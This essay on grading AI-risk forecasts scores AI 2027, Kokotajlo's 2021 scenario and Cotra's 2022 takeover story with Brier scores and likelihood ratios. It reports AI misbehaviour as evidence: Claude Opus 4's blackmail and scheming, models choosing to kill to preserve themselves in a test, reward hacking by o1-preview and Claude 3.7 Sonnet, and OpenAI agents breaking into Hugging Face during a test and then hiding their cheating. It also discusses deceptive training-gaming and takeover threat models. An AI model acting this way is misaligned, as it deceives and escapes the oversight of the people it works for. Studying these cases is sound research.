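One reader objected to the verdict that bioweapon capabilities were "on track". The verdict was based on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their risk levels, but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing the higher level, and OpenAI only that it expected upcoming models to reach it. Another reader asked how predictions about "Agent-1", a fictional model, could be mostly correct when the team's own graph seemed to show Agent-1 with a time horizon of more than a week, which no real model had yet reached.

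### What a pace can show

A pace multiplier is useful when events follow the predicted path at a different speed. Marking every late development as false would hide the difference between a forecast that was three months early and one that was ten years early. The authors can also use the multiplier to update their forecast. In April, the team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that an "Automated Coder" would arrive in 2028 if events moved at 65% of the scenario's speed. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

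The 65% figure for *AI 2027* is a pace rather than a probability, so no proper scoring rule applies to it. It also assumes that events will follow the scenario's path. If a predicted event never happens, its pace keeps falling, so *AI 2027* should state a pace at which the scenario would be abandoned. The pace of benchmarks and revenue in 2025 is also weak evidence of whether *AI 2027* is right about the misaligned superintelligence that comes later. Critics who predicted that progress would stall can't take 65% as confirmation either, because a stall would mean a pace near zero.

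The same team regraded the scenario in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and used 75% to project an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The increase from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. Single measures can also jump. The graders had put valuation at 44% of the predicted speed, but a few months later one of them commented at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that it was about on trend.

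The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI. The survey the team used showed no increase, but the team suspected it was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A commenter trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One author agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey, but also thought the team perhaps should have left public attention out when calculating the pace, since it doesn't affect how fast the technology advances. That is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing if made before the bad result.

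The pace figure also leaves out a major miss. In the scenario's section on mid-2026, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority. As far as the team could tell, this had not happened by August.

FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, studied the team's models in 2025 and predicted that superhuman coders would arrive later than the team expected. A year later, it nevertheless found that many of the scenario's specific predictions were close to reality.

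### Kokotajlo's review of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Collier called his predictions "frighteningly accurate", and Kokotajlo said they had turned out closer to reality than he expected, but neither gave a numerical score. Kokotajlo thought he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but said his forecasts about them were not quantitative enough to show how wrong he had been.

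A reviewer can score such a review without false precision by giving each claim a strict and a lenient grade. For the strict grade, the reviewer resolves every reasonable doubt against the author, and for the lenient grade, in the author's favour. The table shows both grades for seven claims from the interview. These claims are only a sample, so the totals don't measure the whole essay.

| Claim in the 2021 essay | What happened, according to the interview | Strict | Lenient |
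|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI agents appear in 2025 | They did | 1 | 1 |
| They come from training language models on games such as *Diplomacy* | Developers used mathematics, coding and web research instead | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 | Billions do | 1 | 1 |
| The fight over US chip restrictions on China comes in 2024 | It came in 2022 | 0 | 1 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse | 0 | 0 |
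| AI propaganda increases vastly | Probably much less than predicted, but nobody has good data | 0 | 1 |
| Political groups split into separate online worlds, each with its own technology | Not to that extent | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2 of 7** | **4 of 7** |

The essay told the first two rows as one story. Scored as a single claim, that story could count as a success because agents did arrive on time. Scoring the two parts separately shows that Kokotajlo was right about when agents would arrive but wrong about how developers would build them. The propaganda row is uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but says the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing.

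Kokotajlo's essay anticipated that people would press chatbots about their feelings and look for answers that contradicted the companies' official ones. People later did this and posted the results online, where they could end up in the training data for new models. Kokotajlo said he had not predicted that feedback loop and shouldn't get the same credit for it.

The 2026 grading of *AI 2027* is easier to check than this interview because it has numbers, a cutoff date and a public spreadsheet. But in both cases the author helped grade his own work, so neither replaces an independent panel.

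### Rules for partial credit

Before looking at the outcomes, the resolver should fix the scale by writing down which grades are possible, what earns each one, and whether 0.5 means that a prediction came partly true or that the resolver is unsure whether it came true. The same document should list the groups of related predictions and their weights, and set a maximum credit for near misses, with an equal deduction for narrow successes. If a measure later turns out to be bad, the resolver can publish a second total without it but should keep the original.

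The resolver should report strict and lenient scores together. Suppose a writer gave 80% to each of ten claims, of which five came true, two failed and three had mixed outcomes. The average Brier score is 0.34 if the mixed cases count as failures (strict) and 0.16 if they count as successes (lenient). Giving every claim 50% would score 0.25, which lies between the two, so it is unclear whether the writer did better than chance. For claims that the writer gave less than 50%, the lenient reading is that the event did not happen.

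Finally, authors should get no credit for what was already known. The resolver should check each claim against the state of the world on the day of publication, remove any that were already true, and measure numerical progress from that day's level. A claim that something will stay the same can remain only if the author clearly meant it as a forecast. For example, a critic who wrote in early 2025 that AI agents were unreliable should get no credit for it, but a claim that they would still be unreliable at the end of 2027 can be scored as a prediction.

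## Checking whether the claim risked enough to be worth scoring

An excellent score means little if nobody doubted the outcome. Someone who gave a 97% chance that AI companies would release better models within a year would get a Brier score of 0.0009 if they did. The resolver should therefore publish each score with a measure of how much the claim risked.

### Distance from a reference forecast

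A claim is more informative the further it is from the reference forecast, which is the probability an informed outsider would have given at the time. If a forecaster says 90%, the outsider says 50% and the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 in the forecaster's favour. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 in the outsider's favour. Ratios from independent claims multiply, so their logarithms add. For each claim, the logarithm equals the outsider's log score minus the forecaster's, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

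Write *p* for the forecaster's probability and *r* for the reference. If the forecaster is right about the probabilities, the average gain per claim is

Informativeness = *p* ln(*p* / *r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each claim is expected to add in a forecaster's favor if the forecaster's probabilities are correct. For a forecast of 60% against a reference of 50%, it is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, a reasonable standard for strong evidence, takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the forecaster needs about 149 independent claims of this kind.

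| Forecaster | Reference | Nats per claim | Claims needed for 20 to 1 | Claims needed if a fifth of conditions are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 149 | 745 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 | 8 | 40 |
| 97% | 95% | 0.005 | 613 | 3,065 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.14 | 3 | 15 |

The last column is five times the one before it because annulled claims add no evidence. Few writers on AI risk have published even 40 separate conditional predictions, so most individual records are too short to show much. But the bottom row shows that even a mild hedge like "more likely than not" can risk a lot if most informed people thought the event very unlikely.

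These counts are averages, and luck can easily outweigh a small advantage. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 149 claims a 60% probability, while an outsider gives each 50%. The forecaster has only about an even chance of reaching 20 to 1, and there is about one chance in ten that the record will favour the outsider.

The choice of reference can matter as much as the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking or by copying itself. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave this 38% on average. In October 2024 the forecast on the Metaculus question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70%, from only 12 forecasters. An author who gave the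 same event 90% would risk 0.59 nats against the first reference and 0.12 against the second. At those rates, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 5 claims against the first reference and about 26 against the second.

A resolver should therefore pick the reference before looking at the outcome, and prefer a dated forecast from people outside the dispute. If two references are equally defensible, the resolver can publish the result for both. If no dated forecast exists, the resolver has to estimate what an outsider would have predicted, and hindsight bias can distort that estimate too.

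### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

This arithmetic can't be used on a theory that produces no resolved forecasts before the catastrophe it predicts. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made that complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and were replying to critics who think such work could destroy the world.

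They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to produce an unfriendly superintelligence to support their thesis. But they argue that a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. If the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect today's language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, but said afterwards that their theory had been compatible with both.

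Taken literally, the thesis would be falsified if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived. But nobody should run that test to settle an argument, and if the thesis is true, nobody would be left to record the result. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore only lose points on it, which is a good reason to look for earlier tests.

One reply is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster will lose, although nobody can say which moves will be played. Similarly, someone could be right about what a superintelligence would do without being able to forecast how chatbots behave. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a lack of early predictions as proof that a theory is wrong, but it isn't evidence that the theory is right. People are confident about the chess result because they have seen thousands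 of similar games, and they have no such record for superintelligence.

The second reply is that current models are poor evidence. In a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train them to imitate people and then to be friendly to customers, so a model's claim to be friendly is weak evidence of its goals. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

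The cookie analogy is only partly convincing. People know a lot about their colleagues and their motives, and a colleague, unlike a model, hasn't been corrected millions of times until they brought cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right that uninformative evidence can't support an alarming conclusion. If we can learn almost nothing about a model's goals from its friendly behaviour, the case for hostile goals must rest on something else.

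They also write that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the theory would "most naturally predict" such plots. This seems to conflict with their main charge that the theory makes no predictions, because evidence can't count against such a theory. They could answer that the theory does imply plots but its supporters won't admit it. In that case, a resolver should ask the supporters how probable they think a detectable plot is at each level of capability, and hold them to the answer.

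S.K., who replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, argues that we shouldn't expect such plots yet because no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity. This version of the "not yet" defence was reasonable when the essay appeared, but it can't be tested unless someone says what a somewhat more capable model would do.

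Much of the dispute depends on whether such intermediate models will exist long enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and argue that safety methods have to work the first time once AI crosses that line. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage. They compare AI systems in that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but couldn't conquer the world either. If Barnett and colleagues are right, Yudkowsky and Soares' theory should imply something about those systems, such as how often they will resist correction. Supporters of the theory could answer the charge by putting probabilities on those implications now.

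### What would change Cotra's mind

Cotra partly did this in 2022. In *Appendices* she wrote that the main thing that would change her mind was someone showing where her conceptual arguments went wrong. She found it hard to name a realistic experiment that would change her mind, because she thought the models of 2022 were too limited, just as aliens worried about a human spaceship would learn little from mice.

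She thinks the aliens would probably do better to reason from what they already believe. She calls the comparison deliberately extreme and thinks experiments on small models are considerably more promising. But she takes it more seriously than most machine learning researchers seem to, and says the experiments they had shown her left her fairly unmoved.

She nevertheless describes a kind of result that would probably move her views a lot, if researchers produced many examples in different domains:

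1. Show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe training that should encourage it to use that ability, such as rewarding it whenever it approaches a red object.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was correct.

The test follows from her argument that training rewards successful deception. In her view, an optimist who expects the model to stay honest anyway is claiming to know a specific way in which training fails to reach the highest reward. She wants optimists to predict such failures correctly before she relies on one.

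An experiment Cotra mentions elsewhere in the document shows how demanding her test is. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When they later had the agent choose between yellow objects and gems, it chose the yellow objects. That surprised people who expected it to pursue gems, but the result wouldn't pass the test, because pursuing yellow objects and pursuing gems had earned the same reward during training. To pass, the agent would have to ignore the better-rewarded option, and someone would have to predict what it would choose instead.

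Cotra deserves credit for writing this down in advance, but the test is lopsided. She expected most people, including optimists, to think such results would be very hard to produce, so their absence barely supports her view. A resolver would learn more from her own predictions about deception.

### Expected evidence has to balance

A basic rule of probability applies to both sides of this dispute. Write H for a theory and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not appear. Then

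P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Today's confidence in a theory must equal the average of tomorrow's possible levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is, so nobody can expect looking at the evidence to make them more confident on average. If seeing a particular result would raise that confidence, not seeing it must lower that confidence.

The two changes can differ in size. Suppose a reader gives a 30% probability to the theory that today's training produces AI systems with hostile goals. In the first row below, bad behaviour is very likely under both the theory and its rival. In the second row, it is unlikely under both, but five times as likely under the theory.

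| Chance of bad behaviour if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after bad behaviour | Confidence after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |

The second row shows that Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence. If developers train every model to be pleasant, a model is likely to be pleasant whatever its goals, so unpleasant behaviour is more informative. But the reader's confidence still has to fall from 30% to 28% when a test finds no bad behaviour. After ten independent tests with that result, the evidence would favour the rival theory by about 2.3 to 1.

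Barnett and colleagues rely on this kind of accumulation when they point to the millions of people who use AI every day. But those conversations aren't independent. If one round of training taught a model to act friendly, a million friendly conversations with it mostly repeat the same observation. A new model, a new kind of task, or a large increase in what the model could do without being caught or stopped would each be a better test than another million conversations.

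### The six behaviours

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they think fit their "alien drives" theory. They contrast that theory with the view, which they attribute to AI companies, that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six cases are recognisably human and fit a "human drives" theory better. For each case, the table gives a possible explanation that doesn't involve alien drives.

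| Case that Yudkowsky and Soares cite | Possible explanation without alien drives |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms and left itself messages | It imitated schemers in human writing |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario built by Anthropic | They imitated human self-preservation or treated the scenario as fiction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | Training rewarded passing tests, however the model did it |
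| Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler" | It took badly written instructions too far |
| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update | Training rewarded the approval of users |
| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | Sycophantic models agreed with vulnerable people |

How strongly these cases support the theory that AI drives are alien depends on the rival theory. Suppose a list like this had a 95% chance of appearing if AI drives are alien, 90% if they are human and 20% if it is easy to make AIs nice. The list would then favour alien drives over the theory that AIs are easy to make nice by almost 5 to 1, but over human drives by only 1.06 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the six cases count against AIs being easy to make nice, but they haven't shown that the cases favour alien drives over human ones.

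The cheating and the sycophancy support one part of their argument. In both cases, the model apparently learned what its training rewarded, which was not quite what its developers wanted. S.K. interprets the book's main claim about training in much the same way. But a sycophantic model is still far from one that would kill everyone.

A resolver also shouldn't count the list as six successful predictions. All six cases occurred before the book came out, so they can be evidence for the theory but not forecasts that came true. Some of them, such as sycophancy and the harm to vulnerable users, probably share a cause. Yudkowsky and Soares picked the cases from a huge number of interactions, so the resolver needs to know which other behaviours would have counted as support but never appeared.

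Under the balance rule, we then have to consider what Yudkowsky and Soares would conclude if all six behaviours disappeared. If blackmail and cheating support the theory, confidence in it should fall, perhaps only a little, if models stop doing either. Supporters could reasonably reply that more capable models may have learned to hide such behaviour, but they would need to have said beforehand how likely that was. They break the rule if they count blackmail and its disappearance as equally good support for the theory.

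If human-like misbehaviour supports Barnett and colleagues' theory, misbehaviour that isn't human-like has to count against it, but they don't say what that would look like. Almost anything a language model does will resemble something in the human writing it learned from. S.K. suggests two examples that may not be human-like: GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which led it to get users to post about them on Reddit, and the "spiritual bliss" of some Claude models. Barnett and colleagues could call these human-like too, since some human cults have been stranger. But if every possible behaviour counts as human-like, their theory is no easier to test than the one they criticise.

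### Looking for early tests

Arguments like these might be easier to settle if both sides agreed on which questions to track. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find such questions.

In the first study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 22 people spent eight weeks of April and May 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were worried experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the typical worried expert spent 31.

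The median worried expert started at 25% and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about whether powerful AI is coming don't seem to explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%. Rapid progress in AI capabilities is therefore poor evidence for either side, since both expected it eventually.

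The participants proposed questions that might divide them, and the researchers collected forecasts on the best ones. They calculated how much the answer to each question would probably narrow the gap between participants. One of the strongest questions was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a representative pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

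A resolver can learn much more from the same question about who understands near-term AI than about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The median worried expert gave a 25% chance that METR would find those abilities in time, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If METR does find them, the likelihood ratio will be 25 to 1 in favour of the worried experts. If it doesn't, the ratio will be about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the sceptics. But even after a positive finding, the median sceptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at only 1%.

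Some popular topics were nearly useless for that second purpose. Faster economic growth in the US before 2030, for example, would have changed nothing for the median member of either group. One of the questions that mattered most to each side was whether its own respected peers would change their minds. People reasonably learn from those they trust, but this question can't serve as a test because its answer depends on what would persuade the peers.

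### The conditional-tree study

The institute's second study used a more systematic method. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, such as 2030. They also said what their new estimate would be if the event happened. Repeating this for later years produced a "conditional tree", in which each branch shows how the estimate would change.

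The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with detailed criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one. The team used these answers and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven worried experts also answered some of the questions.

To rank the questions, the team used the formula from the start of this section in a different way. The team measured how far each possible answer would move someone's estimate of extinction risk, then averaged the results by how likely that person thought each answer was. They divided this average by the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will occur. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened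 and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The question of whether it will happen is worth about 0.03 nats, or 5% of the maximum of 0.56.

| Event | Due | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: share of maximum | Experts: chance | Experts: share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
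| Investigators or a top laboratory report that an AI system behaved deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 1.0% | 66% | 0.9% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | – | – |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system that sought power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

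Among questions due by 2030, the study's own questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters about extinction as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The question of whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster, for instance, had an informativeness score of 0.00. A scoreboard built from the most popular AI questions may therefore measure skill at forecasting AI without providing any information about extinction.

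The ranking is much less reliable. The question about shutting people out scored high mainly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened. For questions due in 2030, the same people's quick and careful ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The study is more useful for its method of finding tests than for its list of the best ones.

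### Questions that may already have resolved

Most questions in both studies are due in 2030 or later, but the events described in at least two appear to have happened early. This judgment is based on reading the questions, not on official resolutions.

The first is the question about deceptive AI, which resolves as Yes if any one of three conditions is met. The third condition requires only that a top laboratory publicly report that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described strategic deception by an early version of the model, which seems to be enough. The experts gave Yes a 66% chance and the superforecasters gave it 32%, so a Yes favours the experts by about 2 to 1.

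It isn't clear that the forecasters had such a report in mind. The study's short summary of the question describes a costly incident followed by a finding of deception, but a laboratory's own tests could meet the third condition. The superforecasters said a Yes would roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk, but they might reasonably refuse to triple it over behaviour in a test. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who doubt the danger may assume that most events meeting the criteria will do so only technically. McCaslin and colleagues suggested asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, which would show whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

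The second is the question, from the 2023 discussions, of whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. After the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, the answer is almost certainly Yes. The sceptics did better here, with a median forecast of 20% against the worried experts' 10%. That is a ratio of 2 to 1 in the other direction, so the two results together leave the groups about even, though the studies drew on overlapping but not identical groups of people. Neither group had expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from the mathematics question.

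Manifold's prediction market on disabling a power-seeking system, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, was still open in May 2025 and put the chance at 66%. Whoever resolves it may have trouble before 2050, because the criteria don't specify whether withdrawing a model after it hacks something in a test counts as trying to disable it.

One of the 75 questions, due in 2026, resolves as Yes if at least two of three things happen: good journals publish three review articles written solely by AI, three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use, and over 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. The first two depend on what "solely" means when a person chose the topic or typed the prompt, and the third can't be checked until someone runs the survey.

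## Two predictions taken through the whole procedure

Cotra's 2022 essay and a sceptical 2025 blog post are a useful pair because both describe what AI systems will do, and neither author put numbers on most of their predictions. For the verdicts below, a single resolver who already knew the news of 2026 judged both the conditions and the outcomes, so a proper panel could easily reach different verdicts.

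### Sorting Cotra's story into premises and predictions

Cotra told her story about the company Magma and its model Alex in five steps:

1. Magma trains Alex to be good at many tasks and to behave well, as far as its evaluators can tell.
2. The training makes Alex a competent, creative planner.
3. Alex comes to understand its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who run it.
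4. While people are in control, Alex games the training. It appears safe at all times but manipulates people where that earns more reward.
5. When human control slips, Alex tries to take full control, especially of its own rewards.

Steps 1 and 2 are premises, so Cotra gets no credit for them. Steps 3 to 5 are predictions, which can be called awareness, gaming and seeking control. Cotra wrote that these three "seem likely to follow" from the premises by default, and "likely" translates to 60–85%. The only probability she stated for any part of the story, "more likely than not", attaches to the takeover at the end, and translates to 50–70%. (The essay also gives a more than 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years, but that is a claim about timing.)

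The two hedges don't fit together perfectly. A takeover by this route requires awareness, gaming and seeking control. If each has the same chance given the earlier ones, that chance must be at least 79% for all three to have a 50% chance of happening. Cotra's "likely" was therefore probably nearer to 85% than to 60%. But the probabilities people give for the steps of a long story often don't multiply to the one they give for the outcome, so it is safer to keep the whole range for "likely" than to work backwards from the conclusion.

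### Checking the conditions

Whether the capability condition is met depends on the prediction. The predictions about awareness and gaming require only a model that can plan well and work out how people will judge it. The best models of late 2026 can do both, going by their 27-hour time horizons and the Navier–Stokes proof. The condition has not been met for the predictions about seeking control and takeover, which require a world where AI systems do most research, people can no longer follow it, and the systems could defeat all of humanity combined.

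The countermeasure condition failed under the strict 2022 baseline for ordinary safety practice but mostly held under the looser one. The grades below use the looser baseline because it fits Cotra's reasoning better.

The choice of baseline hardly matters for awareness, because none of the newer safety measures keeps a model from learning that it is a model. Cotra expected companies to teach Alex what it was, since that would make it a better assistant.

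### What models know about their own training

Cotra described awareness as a spectrum. Video game characters have none. GPT-3, the best-known language model when she was writing, had little, since it could not consistently predict text about its own design and training. Mice, dogs and schoolchildren have more. She expected Alex to have more still, and compared it to a university student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

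Cotra's prediction passes a lenient test if leading models recognise when someone is testing or training them and act on that knowledge. It passes a strict test only if the models also correctly judge what their evaluators reward, as the student does.

The lenient test seems to have been met. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, models could often tell staged chances for sabotage from real work. The clearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the agents had read about how the test was scored and were planning with the scorer in mind.

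The same case counts against her on the strict test, because the agents misjudged the scorer in a way that the student in Cotra's comparison would not have. The agents expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Within four hours they had a way of cheating that would have worked, and they spent the next five days trying to hide it from the check they expected.

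The lenient verdict is more reasonable for the awareness prediction. The main inference in this part of the essay was that a capable model would know its situation and use that knowledge. The agents did so, even though some of their beliefs about it were wrong. The prediction was also not already true when Cotra made it. In a later talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, she still said that existing models largely lacked a sophisticated understanding of their training.

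It is harder to judge how risky the prediction was, because no dated forecast from an outsider is available. If an informed outsider in 2022 would have given it a 30% chance, and it came true, the likelihood ratio in Cotra's favour is between 2 and 2.8. The ratio would be lower if the outsider had foreseen that companies would simply tell their models what they were.

### Gaming the training

Cotra's prediction about gaming has two parts. Alex knowingly goes against what people want in order to earn more reward, and it looks safe in every test people can devise. The lenient scoring test requires only the first part, shown at more than one company, while the strict one requires both parts.

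There is good evidence for the first part. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test in which METR asked o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to speed up a program that retrains another model. METR told it not to change what the program did. After several failures, o1-preview made the program copy an existing model and add random noise, so that the result looked trained. Nearly all the examples in the article came from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning, as in Cotra's story. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also regularly cheated on coding tasks, and in July 2026 the OpenAI agents tried to disguise the records of their actions.

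Cotra deserves credit only for the "knowingly" part of her prediction, which was that AI systems would understand what people wanted and do something else. By 2022 researchers had already compiled long lists of systems that earned rewards in unintended ways, and her essay links to several of them, so she risked very little by predicting that systems would keep doing so.

Much of this evidence also comes from automatic rewards, such as code tests and benchmark scorers, which were not the kind in dispute. Cotra noted in 2022 that many researchers already considered fully automatic rewards dangerous, and she was arguing with people who thought human feedback would be safer. The best evidence on whether human feedback is safer is the sycophantic ChatGPT update, which apparently came from rewarding users' approval. But a model can learn to flatter people without planning to deceive them, so the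 update is weaker evidence of knowing manipulation than the cheating on code.

Other evidence weakens the inference from cheating on tests to wanting control. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports that a model's reasoning while it took misaligned actions did not resemble the open malice seen in some earlier experiments. The researchers found no case in which it adopted a villainous persona. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study of reward hacking and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. These findings don't directly contradict Cotra, who said that gaming the training was compatible with many different motives.

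The second part of the prediction, about looking safe, has done badly so far. Cotra expected ordinary safety training to remove the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for, until "no safety tests that Magma researchers can set up" would catch Alex misbehaving. She also expected it to eliminate most everyday failures, such as deleting an entire codebase. Yet tests in 2025 and 2026 kept catching models cheating, and the July agents planned their disguises in written reasoning that investigators could read.

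A defender could point to the word "eventually" and say that more capable models will hide their misbehaviour better. That may be true, but it means that Cotra can't take full credit for the gaming prediction yet. Every case of cheating that supports the first part also shows a model failing to look safe. The fairest grade is one success and one failure, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26 if "likely" meant 60% and 0.37 if it meant 85%, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on each part.

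If visible misbehaviour does disappear, that won't settle much either. Cotra pointed out that researchers would stop finding bad behaviour if safety training worked, but also if models had learned to anticipate the tests. If a clean record is equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1.

### Seeking control and takeover

The break-in at Hugging Face is not an early case of the control-seeking that Cotra predicted, although the agents went far outside their task to get a better score. The prediction concerns what happens after people have lost track of what AI systems are doing across the economy. It also requires an attempt to gain lasting control, and the agents were trying to get answers to a test. Someone who counts the incident as a success for this prediction would have to accept that its condition has been met. The takeover prediction would then have to be scored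 as well, and there has been no takeover.

So neither prediction is due yet. Cotra doubted that any experiment could settle them early, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to overthrow humanity, and a capable model might recognise a fake one. In a footnote, she cites the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that a model could wait for a sign too hard to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number.

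The table shows the full resolution. Every reasonable doubt counts against Cotra under the strict reading and in her favour under the lenient one.

| Prediction | Test | Probability | Capability reached? | Only ordinary safety measures? | Strict: grade and Brier score | Lenient: grade and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Models recognise tests and act on it (strict: and judge their evaluators correctly) | 60–85% | Yes | Makes little difference | False, 0.36–0.72 | True, 0.02–0.16 |
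| Gaming | Models knowingly go against people's wishes for reward (strict: and look safe in every test) | 60–85% | Yes | Mostly | False, 0.36–0.72 | True, 0.02–0.16 |
| Seeking control | AI systems try to take lasting control when people lose track of them | 60–85% | No | Mostly | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Takeover | AI systems take over from humanity | 50–70% | No | Mostly | Not yet due | Not yet due |

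Cotra scores zero out of two on the strict reading and two out of two on the lenient one. If awareness counts as a success and gaming as half a success, her average Brier score is 0.21 with a probability of 60% for each prediction and 0.20 with 85%. Both are slightly better than the 0.25 she would get with 50%. The July incident is evidence for both predictions, so they count for less than two independent ones.

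Cotra also has a conflict of interest. She now works at METR and is one of three people who wrote the independent investigation of the incident published by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Her account is the most detailed of those used above, but it concerns her own predictions. A panel should also work from the agents' records and OpenAI's separate report.

### The praise Cotra received in 2025

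Informal verdicts on Cotra have been much more favorable. Rob Wiblin opened an 80,000 Hours interview with her, recorded in late 2025, by listing seven subjects on which she had been "ahead of the curve". He was referring to an earlier interview, *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), not to the 2022 essay, though the two overlap.

| What Wiblin credited her with discussing | Kind of statement | Related part of the 2022 essay |
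|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of what AI systems can do on their own | Research priority | None |
| Probes that read a model's internal activity and stop dangerous conversations | Research priority | Measures beyond the baseline |
| Reading models' written reasoning to monitor them | Research priority | None |
| Growing awareness in models, and the deception it makes possible | Prediction | Awareness and gaming |
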